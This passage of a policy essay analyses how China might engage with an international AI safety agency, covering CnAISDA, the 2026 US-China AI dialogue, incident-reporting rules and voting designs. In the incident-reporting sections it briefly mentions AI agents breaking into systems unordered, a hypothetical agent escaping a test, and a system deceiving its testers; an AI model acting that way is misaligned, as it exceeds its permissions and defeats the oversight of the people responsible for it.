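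CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. The British and American institutes test advanced models, but CnAISDA did not appear to have that task when Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025. Some of its members do run tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. An AI safety agency would therefore find Chinese experts to talk to, but not an organisation with the authority to open laboratories to inspection or demand reports from companies.

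Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. They also found that CnAISDA's scientists may be influencing the leadership. Xi's 2026 warning about loss of control is consistent with such influence, although a leader can adopt the scientists' vocabulary without adopting their proposals. CnAISDA's existence more clearly shows that China was willing to discuss advanced AI outside the UN, so an agency would not have to be a UN body to attract China.

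China has also created its own global AI cooperation organisation, which it proposed in July 2025 and launched a year later. Chinese speeches from the same period focus more on access for poorer countries than on limits for developers. In Shanghai, Xi offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reported.

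The new organisation could help an AI safety agency by training officials in countries that have few specialists. It could also weaken the agency by giving China an alternative to it and offering a ready-made forum to governments that disliked the agency's rules.

### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

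The United States and China published separate accounts of the talks. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term for AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's account kept the ordinary name.

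On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there had been technical-level conversations but nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

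No public report appears to confirm that the November round of AI talks took place, or that either side cancelled it. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and some news coverage treated that meeting as the talks. But Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed a separate round for the 27th, and on 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still listed the next round as due that month.

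After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's much less specific version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

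The dialogue shows that China will discuss AI risks directly with its main rival, but it is weak evidence that a treaty would follow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Because the talks run through the trade negotiations, a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt them.

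### Reporting a serious AI incident

The incident channel resembles a rule that an AI safety agency might adopt early. For example, the agency might propose that every member report serious AI incidents to it within 24 hours, as WHO members must report outbreaks.

China would probably support rules for reporting AI incidents. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account associated with China's state broadcaster, argued that China and the United States should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. It also called for consequences for failing to report, which the WHO's regulations lack. The commentary quotes a person involved in the Chinese side of the talks, but it does not commit the government.

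The first dispute would be over what counts as an "incident". The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. China might add false information spread with AI, which it has proposed making a crime under the cybercrime protocol. The United States would probably object. Both governments would want to exclude military systems, as the UN's AI panel does.

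The easiest incidents to agree on are probably those in which AI agents break into systems without being ordered to. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government had a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Each side would benefit from an early message, so this part of the duty is largely self-enforcing.

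Negotiators would then have to decide when the 24 hours begin. Suppose an agent escapes from a test on day 0, its developer notices on day 2 and tells a ministry on day 4, and the ministry finishes assessing the event on day 13. If the 24 hours begin with the government's assessment, as under the WHO's rules, the report is due on day 14, but if they begin when the developer notices, it is due on day 3. China's record on sovereignty suggests it would prefer the government's assessment as the starting point, with reports passing through one government office.

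Companies would also need a legal duty to inform their governments. Leading American and Chinese AI companies do not currently provide the information that a safety channel between the two countries needs, according to 李 and 赫德林's commentary in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*. Some American states require incident reports, but no federal law does, and two bills that would change this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not require them to notify a regulator either. The United States therefore could not reliably comply if the agency adopted its rule now.

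Even with suitable laws, the agency would struggle to detect unreported incidents. The WHO learned about the outbreak in Wuhan from a public website and press reports, because sick people go to hospital and doctors talk. But if an AI system deceives its testers inside a laboratory, only the developer may know. The most likely outside evidence would come from foreign intelligence or a whistleblower. China fought the use of foreign intelligence in the test ban talks, and would have the same reason to do so here.

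China would therefore probably accept the duty and report incidents that had already affected other countries. If foreigners did not know about an incident, and it embarrassed the Party or involved a state laboratory, China would be more likely to delay or say nothing. An American company in the same position would also be tempted to keep quiet, but journalists and courts in the United States would make concealment harder.

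### Rules that could limit obstruction

Qualified-majority voting would prevent one state from blocking a decision, as the cybercrime committee's two-thirds rule did when Iran objected. For inspections, founders could go further and copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for surprise inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them. On a council of 41, China would then need 30 other members to vote with it to stop an inspection. If inspections instead required two-thirds approval, China would need only 13 other members to withhold support.

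The objection to relying on majority votes is that members rarely use the voting powers they have, and no state has ever requested a surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Majorities can also favour China, as the Human Rights Council's vote on Xinjiang showed. China is one of the two leading AI powers, so an agency that outvoted it on something important might lose the member whose laboratories most concerned the others. China won a higher threshold for approving test ban inspections by threatening to stay out of the treaty, because other states wanted it to join.

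An independent secretariat would make it harder for any government to control what members learn. The agency could choose its head by secret ballot for a single term and refuse earmarked donations. China's defeat at WIPO suggests that secret ballots limit its economic pressure. But the UN already forbids its staff to take instructions from governments, and Wu Hongbo still defended China's interests in office. Independence would not make a government hand over information either, as the WHO found in January 2020. Staffing would also be a problem, because few people can evaluate the most advanced models without having worked for the companies that build them, so China could complain that the inspectors were American in outlook.

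The record better supports a separate scientific track, since China accepted a UN panel that publishes without government approval. But China may have accepted this only because the panel's reports have no consequences. If a scientific finding automatically stopped a company from releasing a model, governments would probably fight over appointments and demand a say in the text. The agency's founders could keep the findings separate from the rules, but then governments could ignore the findings.

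Founders could test a state's commitment before giving it any power to obstruct. They could admit it to voting membership only after it had passed an incident-reporting law and opened its main laboratories to scheduled visits. In his Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, and an agency could also make such duties a condition of entry. The chemical convention shows that China will accept demanding terms when they apply to everyone and it would lose trade by staying out.

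The United States would currently fail the reporting condition because it has no federal law that would meet it. If the founders exempted the United States, China could fairly complain of double standards. If they enforced the condition, the agency might begin without either country, and its members would have agreed on strict rules for laboratories mostly outside their territory. Requiring both countries to ratify before the agency starts work would avoid that outcome, but either could then keep the agency from ever starting, just as the requirement that 44 listed states ratify the test ban has kept that treaty from entering into force.
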